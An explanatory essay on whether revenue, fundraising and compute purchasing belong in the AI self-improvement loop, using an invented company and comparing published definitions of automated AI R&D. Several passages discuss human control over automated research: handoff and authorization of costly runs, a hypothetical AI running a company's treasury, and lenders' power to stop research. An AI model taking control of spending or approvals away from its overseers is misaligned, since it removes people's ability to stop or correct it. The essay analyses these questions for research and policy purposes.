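# Revenue, fundraising and capital allocation in the AI self-improvement loop

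## How AI products pay for more computing power

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell access to their models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT. They spend most of this income, together with money from investors and lenders, on computing power. They use the computing power to build better models, which bring in more customers and more money. This is the economic feedback loop. It runs alongside the software loop, in which AI helps to find better algorithms, and those algorithms make better AI on the chips a company already has. When people speak of AI improving itself, they usually mean the software loop. Whether the economic loop should also count as self-improvement matters for judging claims that AI research has been automated and for modeling how fast AI will improve.

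### What the computing power is for

AI companies use computing power, which the field calls "compute", mainly for training, experiments and serving users. Training produces a model by having large numbers of chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Experiments are trial runs that researchers use to find out what is worth including in training. Serving users means running the finished model each time a customer makes a request. Engineers call any use of a finished model "inference".

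AI companies appear to spend most of their research compute budgets on work other than the final training of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs for OpenAI's released models took about a tenth of its spending on research compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were roughly 23% and 12%, respectively. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies, though they differ widely in size and business. The training costs quoted in newspapers often cover only the final run.

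Some inference is used for research instead of serving customers, because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) now do part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat this inference as a separate research input, and found no public data on how much any company spends on it. "Research compute" therefore covers training, experiments and research agents.

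Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, here mainly data centres and chips. A hyperscaler is a company, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta, that runs data centres on a very large scale. A company can raise money by selling shares, which give buyers part ownership and a profit only if the company does well, or by taking on debt, which it must repay with interest regardless of how well it does.

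AI developers often don't own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips. When a developer rents, the cloud company records the capital expenditure and the developer records an operating expense.

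### One turn of the loop

An invented company, Tarn, makes the circuit easier to follow. Tarn rents all its chips. Its accounts for one year, in billions of dollars, are these:

| Money in | | Money out | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers | 30 | Compute for serving customers | 15 |
| Money from outside | 30 | Staff and other costs | 5 |
| | | Research compute | 40 |
| **Total** | **60** | **Total** | **60** |

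The headings are close to those the research group Epoch AI uses for real AI companies. Tarn has $10 billion of revenue left after the costs of serving customers and running the business, and it spends $40 billion on research compute. Its self-funded share is therefore a quarter, and outside finance covers the rest.

Once a model is finished, Tarn's managers decide whether to release it, in which products, at what price and with what limits on use. Customers then decide whether to pay, and this year they pay $30 billion. The cost of serving them is mostly a technical matter. Supplying ordinary software to one more user costs almost nothing, but with AI, ten times heavier use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Serving customers uses half of Tarn's revenue before any is available for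 research.

Next, Tarn's directors, investors and lenders decide how much to spend. The directors could keep the remaining $10 billion as profit, but they put all of it into research compute. The investors and lenders add $30 billion. Real developers also need outside funding. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned deployments that cost far more than the largest laboratories' current profits.

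In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar lists what persuades investors: growth in users and workloads, commitments from business customers, how fully existing capacity is used, revenue, and progress in the models. Revenue therefore provides cash and also helps attract investment, but the self-funded share measures only the cash. If Tarn's sales had come to $10 billion, it would have lost more than the missing $20 billion in revenue, because some of its investors would probably have stayed away.

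Tarn then orders the chips by signing a contract with a hyperscaler, whose own executives decide whether to build the data centre and how to pay for it. This takes time. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes commitments that run years ahead, with the money released in stages as signs of demand appear. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) points out that laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will want it. Buying too much reduces their margins, and buying too little sends customers to a rival. The chips that Tarn switches on this year therefore depend on a guess its managers made some time ago about this year's sales.

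Once the chips are running, managers divide them between research and serving customers. Tarn gives research $40 billion of its $55 billion of compute, or nearly three quarters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's split in 2025 was closer to even. Chips used for research earn nothing that year, while chips used to serve customers contribute to the next model only through the income or the experience with users that they bring.

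The last step is the research itself, in which scientists, engineers and a growing number of AI agents choose experiments, run them and train the new model. Claims that AI research has been automated are mostly about this step. People still make many of the decisions here, but they can't choose how much the model improves for the money spent.

Growth alone does not end a company's reliance on investors, as a second turn of the loop shows. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that doubling a developer's compute could more than double its revenue, since the developer can run twice as many copies of its models and also train better ones. If sales and costs only double, Tarn's sales rise to $60 billion and its serving and staff costs to $40 billion, leaving $20 billion. If Tarn also doubles its spending on research compute, to $80 billion,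 it must raise $60 billion from outside, twice as much as before, and it still funds only a quarter of the research budget itself. That share rises only if the money left after costs grows faster than the research budget.

### Cause, task and decision

Three questions about this money are easy to confuse: whether it causes AI progress, whether raising it is a research task, and who decides how to spend it.

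Money clearly contributes to progress at Tarn. Without outside finance, its spending on research compute would drop from $40 billion to $10 billion, and the next model would come later or be worse. Cunningham and colleagues, whose equations can describe a whole economy or a single firm's revenue, call the effect self-evident at the level of the firm. The size of the effect is less certain. Friar reports that OpenAI's compute and revenue each grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, and interprets this as revenue following compute. But compute could instead have followed revenue, or investors' money could have raised both.

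AI research and development here means the work of finding, testing and building improvements to AI systems. Tarn's finance chief does none of this when she negotiates a loan. The loan contributes to AI progress, but so does electricity, and generating electricity isn't AI research either. Some jobs are borderline. A manager who chooses which of two teams gets ten thousand chips is setting both a budget and a direction of research.

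Who controls the spending is also a separate question from who does the research. Suppose AI agents took over every experiment at Tarn, from the first idea to the finished model, while the directors still voted on the budget. Money would cause progress as before, and people would still control the money. Whether Tarn had "fully automated" its research would then depend on whether voting on the budget counts as research. If an AI system instead ran the treasury while human scientists did all the science, AI would control the spending, but the research would be no more automated than before.

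### Good and Solomonoff

The best-known early argument for an AI feedback loop leaves out money. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good remarks that a machine could improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment, but he doesn't say what the equipment or the better machines would cost, or who would pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues object that the explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input holds the loop back. One such input is compute, which costs money.

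Good does discuss money a few paragraphs later, with some humour. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, called that amount a "keynes", and valued the ultraintelligent machine at a million keynes, or a "megakeynes". He thought backers would hardly put up more than a thousandth of a keynes (£100 million), and that even this might be hard to get "without first building the machine". He also expected that by about 1980 the feats of people and computers working closely together would encourage large grants. This is a sort of funding loop, in which money comes from demonstrations rather than from sales as in Tarn's, but it plays no part in Good's explosion argument.

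Spending became an explicit term twenty years later. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote down what Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity, the point at which progress runs away. It has two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on AI computers. Then

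d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

In the upper equation, the community grows at a rate equal to spending multiplied by what each dollar buys. In the lower equation, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, so that *x* would double every four years, which he took to be the trend, if the community stayed at size 1.

To combine them, differentiate the upper equation while holding *R* constant. The growth rate of *c* then changes at the rate *A c* (d*c*/d*t*), and integrating from the starting values gives

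d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive *R*. *R* = 1 means spending enough, at starting prices, to add the equivalent of the whole human community in one year. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Exact integration gives figures only about a tenth of a year lower.

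He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives *R* = 0.1, so the infinity would come eleven years after that point. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the period.

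In this model, any spending above zero leads to the explosion. If *R* is zero, the community stays at 1 and prices keep halving every four years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold, from *R* = 1 to *R* = 0.01, makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing. These results depend on strong assumptions, chiefly that each researcher's contribution to cheaper computing never shrinks as the easy discoveries run out, and that machines last forever.

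*R* is a fixed amount of money that comes from outside each year. The machines earn nothing, so the community's budget doesn't grow as it becomes more capable, and no investor increases or stops funding in response to the results. In Tarn's terms, the research budget would be $40 billion every year regardless of sales. Solomonoff's essay does mention commercial income, but as harmful to research. He complained that the recent success of AI products had lured many bright graduate students away from general theory and into industry.

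## What published definitions of AI research and development say about money

Whether a vote on Tarn's budget counts as research depends on what "AI research and development" covers. Several groups have published definitions since 2024, mostly because they wanted to know how much of the work AI can do, and they mention money only in passing. Their opening sentences are too broad to help much. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) starts from the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, which could include negotiating the loan that pays for the chips or guarding the data centre. The tasks the groups list, the staff they count and the decisions they want to track show more clearly how they classify financial work.

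### One definition read closely

After a broad opening, Chan and colleagues list four activities: coming up with research ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They define automation as using AI to carry out parts of this pipeline, which does not include running a company's treasury.

The paper proposes fourteen measures of automation and its effects. One is the number of AI researchers at a company, since a fall could mean that AI is doing more of the work. The count excludes people who build products on top of existing models, as well as business, operational, marketing and legal staff. A finance chief would presumably fall under "business". Chan and colleagues recognise that the count also changes as companies hire and fire with the funding cycle, but they treat this as a distortion to watch for.

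Another measure is a survey of researchers about AI's part in high-stakes research decisions, such as launching a training run, deploying a model or dividing compute among teams. At Tarn, dividing the research chips means dividing nearly the whole research budget. The person who does this may be an executive whom the headcount leaves out, so the headcount rule alone would give a different boundary for AI research and development than the survey would.

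By Chan and colleagues' definition, the Tarn manager who decides which of two teams gets ten thousand chips is making a research decision, but the colleague who borrows the money is not. The directors' vote to give research $40 billion this year instead of $30 billion is harder to classify. None of the four activities covers it, though "scaling up" a training run, which is on the survey's list of decisions, comes close.

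### Dividing the compute

Chan and colleagues took their activities roughly from Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), for which he interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each about their daily work. Owen used "AI R&D" to mean the work tasks of such people, and left out chip design to keep the question manageable. A definition based on interviews depends on who is interviewed. Owen chose people for their technical experience, and although two of them mostly managed others, none had the job of raising money.

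Owen's chart of the work does include "compute allocation", listed under organising distributed training (spreading one training run over many chips), alongside writing scripts that submit jobs and tracing network faults. One interviewee described painstakingly keeping a spreadsheet of training jobs and looking up how to submit them to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. This work has little in common with the decision in Chan and colleagues' survey, despite the similar name. An agent could take over the spreadsheet without anyone at the company losing any say over which team gets the chips. A company that reports that AI now "allocates compute" could mean either the spreadsheet work or the decision.

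*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) puts the task of allocating research compute higher up, with research scientists. The report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government and universities. It divides the work between research engineers, who mostly write and fix code, and research scientists, who form hypotheses and set priorities. Giving compute allocation to the scientists seems right, because a scientist who ranks ten ideas and has chips for only three is also deciding how to use the compute.

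Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks at leading AI companies, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement). The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The compilers tried to split tasks finely wherever the work needs research "taste", such as the choice of whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour. Scaling up a recipe means spending more on it, so this scientific judgement is also a spending decision.

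Epoch AI's introduction to the list doesn't mention setting budgets or raising funds. The tasks themselves are in a companion document, so the introduction alone can't settle whether the list covers them. The list does cover one part of the economic feedback loop, because its Run category includes keeping the service that customers use stable and fast, work that brings in revenue. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, exclude people who build customer products from their headcount.

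Counting fundraising as part of AI research matters more for some claims about automation than for others. Suppose a company has automated all sixty tasks on a list, and someone then adds fundraising, which people still do, as a sixty-first. If every task has equal weight, the automated share drops from 100% to 98.4%. The extra task makes a claim of full automation false, but it hardly affects a claim that AI does "most" or "90%" of AI research.

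### Obtaining the money

Toner and colleagues are unusually direct about fundraising. They call running experiments and training AI systems the core functions of AI research and development. They add that, in practice, an organisation also depends on other functions, including raising money, buying or renting computing hardware, managing that hardware and managing office space. They therefore treat fundraising as necessary for research but not as part of its core.

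The report treats hardware less consistently. Its definition includes designing and manufacturing better hardware, as far as this improves AI, so an engineer who helps make an improved chip is doing AI research and development, but the person at Tarn who orders the chip isn't. The report counts managing hardware among the "other functions", yet later puts managing computing clusters on the lowest rung of a ladder of AI research tasks. This affects the meaning of "full automation", which Toner and colleagues use for AI systems driving the entire process. If the process is only the core, a laboratory whose agents run every experiment has achieved full automation. If it includes manufacturing, AI has to run the chip factories as well, but neither reading requires AI to handle the laboratory's finances.

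The Frascati Manual of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the standard for research statistics, distinguishes doing research from funding it. Under the current edition, from 2015, statisticians ask the organisation that does the work how much it spent and, separately, where the money came from. A charity or ministry that only collects and distributes research funds is not doing research. Research spending includes capital expenditure on buildings and equipment for research use. It can also include a share of a central finance office's costs as overhead, although the office's staff do not count as research personnel.

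By these rules, the chips that Tarn uses for research count as research spending, and the finance chief who raised the money for them is not a researcher. Toner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. But the manual was not written with automation in mind, and a rule that stops statisticians from counting the same money twice can't settle whether an AI system that depends on human investors is improving itself.

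The nearest thing to an exception is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor database after which Epoch AI named its list. It describes the tasks of about a thousand occupations, and Epoch AI considers "Computer and Information Research Scientists" about the closest it gets to an AI researcher at a leading company. O\*NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists* lists fifteen tasks, the last of which is to "approve, prepare, monitor, and adjust operational budgets". Another listing of the same data, also titled *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, classes this as a supplemental task. The occupation evidently includes people who run departments, since directing a department's daily operations is also on the list. Approving budgets is more financial responsibility than researchers have under most of the AI definitions, but raising money is not one of the fifteen tasks.

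### Approving an expensive run

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines "handoff" as the process by which AI companies delegate all their research and development functions to AI agents. It divides these functions into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. The decisions include "authorization", the approval of steps that would do severe or lasting damage if they turned out to be wrong. Its examples include approving a costly run of pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, and scaling up experiments.

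Suppose Tarn's agents choose the ideas, design and run the experiments and analyse the results, but its directors must approve every large run. All four of Chan and colleagues' activities are then automated, but the handoff is incomplete by Pistillo and colleagues' definition, which requires that no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes the work. The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. Owen wanted to know which tasks AI could take over, so a ten-minute approval matters little. Pistillo and colleagues worry about people losing control of AI, so they may consider that approval the most important part of the process.

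Even this wider definition does not extend to investors, because its examples of authorization do not include raising money. The examples also leave unclear whether setting a budget counts. If Tarn's directors fix the yearly total and let agents choose every run within it, no human approves any particular run, but the total still limits how large a run can be. The yearly vote could count as an authorization or as a condition under which the research is done.

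The texts line up as follows.

| Text | Dividing compute or a budget | Obtaining money or chips |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | Inside, as part of organising training runs | Chip design outside |
| Toner and colleagues | Inside, as a scientist's task | Raising money and buying hardware outside the core; making better hardware inside |
| Chan and colleagues | Inside, as a high-stakes decision | Absent from the four activities; business staff not counted |
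| Epoch AI | Choosing what to scale up is inside | Not mentioned in the introduction to the list |
| O\*NET OnLine | Inside, including approval of operating budgets | Not listed |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Inside, including approval of costly runs | Not among the examples |

Published definitions usually treat dividing a given amount of compute as research, but they usually class obtaining it as something else or don't mention it. Toner and colleagues considered fundraising and put it outside the core. That explicit exclusion is stronger evidence than a list of researchers' tasks that doesn't mention fundraising, since the list may leave it out only because researchers seldom do it.

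### What spending figures measure

Some proposed measures of automation are amounts of money or compute, but they are not evidence of who controls the spending. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how a company divides its compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (which includes running research agents) and serving customers. A shift towards internal inference, especially relative to serving customers, could mean that agents are doing more of the research.

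It could also mean that sales were poor. Suppose $10 billion of Tarn's research compute runs agents and $15 billion of compute serves customers. Investors then press for more revenue, so Tarn moves $5 billion of compute from training to serving customers. The ratio of internal to external inference falls from two thirds to a half, although the agents are doing the same work. Chan and colleagues also warn that market conditions and investor demands may heavily influence the split.

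Their other financial measure is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = (compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100

The total includes wages, compute and other costs. The share should rise when AI takes over work that people used to do, because money moves from wages to compute. Chan and colleagues point out that bigger training runs, changes in chip prices or waste can also raise it. These causes are hard to tell apart, as Tarn's accounts show. This example assumes that $4 billion of Tarn's $5 billion in staff and other costs belongs to research.

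| Case | Research compute ($ billion) | Research staff and other costs ($ billion) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 40 | 4 | 90.9% |
| Investors pay for twice the compute | 80 | 4 | 95.2% |
| Agents replace half the staff | 40 | 2 | 95.2% |
| Outside finance disappears | 10 | 4 | 71.4% |

Doubling the compute has the same effect on the share as halving the other costs, so a rise to 95.2% could come from a successful stock sale or from a large step in automation. In the last case the share falls by almost twenty percentage points, though the agents may be no less capable. The share is already so high that replacing every researcher could add only nine points.

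Capital shares can also be hard to compare between companies because chip costs can be reported in different ways. Chan and colleagues regard separating compute costs from wages as straightforward accounting, and think standard tax definitions of research could help. For a company that rents its chips, like Tarn, the yearly compute cost is roughly the rent. A company that owns its chips could report the whole purchase in the year it bought them, which would make its capital share vary sharply from year to year, or spread the cost over their working life, which would keep the share fairly smooth. Anyone comparing the two companies needs to know which method the owner used.

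The capital share also doesn't show who made the spending decision. It rises to 95.2% whether Tarn's directors or an AI system in control of the treasury orders another $40 billion of compute. Toner and colleagues propose tracking how research spending divides among categories such as staff, AI tools, agents and compute. They read the figures as evidence of what the company expects from AI, which assumes that people still control the spending. For instance, the ratio of compute for AI-designed experiments to compute for human-designed ones could show how far a company's leaders trust the agents' research taste.

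Evidence about control has to come from records of decisions. In their survey, Chan and colleagues ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made recommendations that people adopted with little change. They also suggest that companies list what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run. Pistillo and colleagues propose a more specific measure, the amount of compute for experiments that agents may allocate at their own discretion. At Tarn, that amount could be zero even if the capital share were 95%, or $40 billion even if the capital share hadn't changed.

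In a footnote, Chan and colleagues mention a broader version of the capital share, from work by Trammell. It would measure how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain, including chip factories and power stations. Even if this measure reached 100%, investors could still refuse to fund the research, because they contribute capital rather than labour.

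## Arguments for counting revenue and investment inside or outside

An investor who can refuse to fund AI research has power over it without doing any of it. Some people count money as part of AI research and development because of that power, while others leave it out because the investor does no research. They disagree about whether a claim that AI research and development is automated should describe who has power over the research or who does it.

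### Why fundraising might not count

The simplest argument for leaving money out is that research produces new knowledge, while negotiating a loan produces cash and a contract. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) similarly requires research and development to be novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A loan negotiation is uncertain and may be creative, but it produces no finding that another researcher could use. The manual also advises against treating a demonstration for potential investors as research, unless it has a clear role in a research project. So when Tarn shows a half-finished model to its lenders, it is raising money, even though its scientists built the model. Feasibility studies for research projects do count as research, so an engineer who estimates how many chips a training run needs is doing research.

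But the manual also treats human input as inherent to the creativity that research requires. Taken literally, this means that a laboratory staffed entirely by AI agents would do no research. The argument from knowledge doesn't depend on the manual, but it establishes only what kind of work fundraising is, and progress could still stop without the money.

Another argument for counting funding outside the loop is that a claim of full automation should presumably describe what AI can do. Funding also depends on interest rates, the law and competing investments. If the claim covered funding, a rise in interest rates could make it false without any change in the AI. Research in every industry needs money, too. A drug company whose machines did all its laboratory work would still need shareholders, and few people would call its laboratory only partly automated for that reason.

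Several definitions fit this reasoning. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe full automation as AI that could substitute for any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability" from automation. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost, even if regulation or slow adoption keeps people in those jobs.

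The words "at equal cost" make the definition of automatable research depend on prices. If chip rents doubled, some research would no longer count as automatable, even though the AI's abilities had not changed. Ability and money are therefore hard to separate completely, but the price of compute is a separate question from who pays for it.

Full automation could still be achievable if money were counted as part of the loop, because a company could pay for its research out of sales and an AI system could in principle run its treasury. But the claim that the loop is fully automated would then depend on customers, lenders and courts as well as on AI, which is a good enough reason to hesitate before including money.

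### Progress on the chips already running

Even someone who thinks money matters may be able to ignore it for a while. Eth and Davidson examined how the software loop would run if AI did all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

They illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The next doubling then needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.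 Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

To find out which case is realistic, they looked at how many times software quality had doubled for each doubling of total research effort. Any number above 1 implies acceleration. From past data they estimated roughly 1 to 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because compute had been growing throughout the period, so the range includes both outcomes. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which also holds compute fixed, suggests that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

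Software progress could be fast even if it later fizzles. With a value of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with a year of progress at today's pace, including the gains from more and better chips. Money for new chips might therefore hardly matter for a claim about the next twelve months.

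The main objection is that researchers may need growing compute to discover better algorithms. Each increase in scale may have exposed a new set of easy discoveries, and with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have no new scale to explore. Eth and Davidson take this seriously but reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute.

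Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Epoch AI points to another possible constraint, which is the difficulty of getting a great many AI researchers to work usefully in parallel. That would slow the software loop without strengthening the case for counting money as part of the loop, because funding doesn't make the work easier to divide.

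A more practical difficulty is that a company has to keep paying for its chips even if it never adds any. A data centre's owner pays for electricity and repairs, and a company that rents pays the full rent. Tarn's research chips cost it $40 billion a year. Eth and Davidson's argument implies that Tarn might do without more money for a year, but not that it could do without the money it already receives.

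### Why obtaining compute might count

The argument for including money concerns the longer term. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. They observe that progress in algorithms has historically depended on this growth, and that a shortage of capital could limit it in future. If so, a system that does all the research but can't obtain compute will eventually slow down, and it seems odd to call such a system fully self-improving.

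Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if growth gets faster as AI improves while all outside inputs stay fixed. Whether acceleration meets this definition can depend on whether revenue and investment count as part of the system, a boundary they don't draw themselves. Their simpler models treat compute as an outside input. In their model with economic feedback loops, AI's output pays for the compute, which makes compute part of the system. If a company's progress speeds up only because rising sales pay for more chips, the acceleration is self-sustaining in the model with economic loops but not in the simpler ones. Anyone who uses the term therefore needs to list the inputs they are holding fixed.

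The looser phrase "recursive self-improvement" has the same problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that some people use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for fully autonomous growth. Under the first definition, a company that spends its chatbot revenue on training might already qualify. A company that depends on loans does not meet the last definition if "fully autonomous" covers supplies as well as research.

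An objection to counting revenue and investment inside the loop is that it leaves no natural place to stop, because AI progress also needs power stations, chip factories and copper mines. Including money would not make the system self-contained, even if money is treated as special because it buys the other inputs, since a rich company still can't buy chips that nobody has made.

Another argument for inclusion is about control. People often worry that they might lose the ability to stop automated research. If lenders can stop it by withholding money, people still have that ability, and a description that leaves out the lenders is misleading. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) addresses control of resources in its proposal but not in its definition of "fully automated", which is that AI systems run the entire research and development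 process. The paper was written after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. It proposes encouraging companies, once certain risk thresholds are crossed, to move compute and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work, serving customers or new applications.

A funder's power to refuse money seems to deserve its own entry in any account of automated research, rather than being counted as part of the research. Landlords can also stop research without being researchers. The power to refuse may also weaken with time. Forethought warns that policies built around hardware could fall behind if software improves quickly on existing chips, and a lender's veto over new chips has the same weakness.

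### What a chip can earn

In 80,000 Hours' example of the economic feedback loop, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run can do the work of a human knowledge worker, so it could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. The profit buys more chips, which earn more money. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop. Leading AI companies have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold.

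The weak point is the price of a chip's work, because the first such chip would compete with a person but, by the hundred-millionth, chips would compete mostly with each other. The article's own forecast is billions of AI workers for hire at "tens of cents per hour". At 30 cents, a chip that cost $2 an hour and did one worker's job would lose $1.70 an hour, and it would have to do the work of seven to cover its costs. Better software could make that possible, but the chip's profit would then depend on the software loop as well. By the article's own account, an extra chip would also eventually earn less than it cost to produce if there were no robots.

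The loop can work even if prices fall somewhat. Falling prices would limit how long it lasts more than whether it starts. If, for illustration, each doubling in the number of chips cut what a chip earns by 30%, total income would still rise by 40%. With running costs fixed at $2 an hour, a chip that starts out earning $20 an hour would become unprofitable after seven doublings, and one that starts at $200 after thirteen. At one doubling a year, which is roughly the current growth in chip production by the article's estimate, that would take seven and thirteen years respectively.

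So far the figures support 80,000 Hours. If revenue grows at least as fast as compute, income per unit of compute isn't falling. The article suggests that AI is still a small part of the economy, with many uses left to find, and that the few leading companies can charge well because their models are clearly better. Either condition could change. Competition could also leave most of the benefit with customers, so AI companies couldn't spend it on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that chatbot users already gain substantially more than the companies earn.

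The article also argues, less securely, that reinvested revenue should increase computing power more than proportionally, because doubling investment in chips has yielded roughly five times as much computing power. That figure comes from a study of semiconductor research effort, which rose 18-fold over about four decades, doubling roughly every ten years. It doesn't describe chip purchases, so an AI company that doubles its chip order next year won't get five times the compute.

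Even if every premise held, it would follow only that revenue speeds up AI progress, not that selling is a research task. The timing also differs, since 80,000 Hours associates the software loop with an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and the loops through chips and robots with a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

### When customers change slowly

A chip earns $20 an hour only if somebody has reorganised their work enough to use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the background to this view a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

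Kapoor and his co-authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests of it. Their doubts about current systems are about open-ended research, not money. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

Their thesis is about AI's effects on society, but it also has implications for financing. A hospital that needs three years to reorganize its work around AI will probably not pay much for AI in the meantime. If many customers are like this, revenue will lag behind what the models can do, and the speed of the economic feedback loop will depend on how quickly customers adopt AI. AI companies will then need outside finance for longer or have to grow more slowly.

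Compute could still grow quickly, because investors can pay in advance for demand they expect later. The software loop could also proceed before hospitals adopt AI, since an AI company can use its own agents for its research. Some customers change much faster than others, and a few fast-moving industries might provide a great deal of revenue. Kapoor and colleagues give no reason to classify finance as research or to leave it out of the loop. If they are right, though, a company could automate its research long before its customers pay for all of it.

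### Four questions about a boundary

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. It helps to ask these four about anything that someone wants to count in or out:

1. Is it a research task?
2. Would progress stop without it, and how soon?
3. Does the loop turn within the period claimed?
4. Can a human refuse?

Suppose AI agents have replaced all of Tarn's researchers, and the company announces that the agents will make three years of research progress in the next twelve months. Its $30 billion of outside finance now comes entirely from lenders. A month later, the lenders lose confidence and stop lending.

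Borrowing isn't a research task, so Tarn's research is as automated as before. The same agents do all of it on fewer chips. They also have a new research task, deciding which experiments to drop.

Progress would slow sharply but would not necessarily stop. Sales leave Tarn $10 billion for research compute, a quarter of what it had been spending, and the salaries it no longer pays add at most $4 billion. Because Tarn rents its chips, it loses most of them as soon as the contracts allow, or when it fails to pay. If software efficiency doubled twice, Tarn could run as many AI researchers as before on the remaining quarter of its compute. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months today and guesses that it would double every one or two months after full automation. That suggests Tarn would recover in two to four months, but it would probably take longer because Tarn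 now has fewer researchers looking for improvements and less compute for experiments. A company that owned its chips would have kept them all and needed money only to run them.

The twelve-month period matters because losing the loans that pay this year's rent would probably ruin the announcement, while losing those for data centres that open in two years would not affect it. Sales could in principle replace the rent loans. If serving customers still takes half of revenue and other costs stay at $5 billion, Tarn needs $90 billion in sales to fund its old research budget, three times its current sales. At the four- to fivefold yearly growth that 80,000 Hours reports, reaching that level would take eight to ten months. But the companies that grew that fast were also tripling or quadrupling their compute, and Tarn has just lost most of its research chips.

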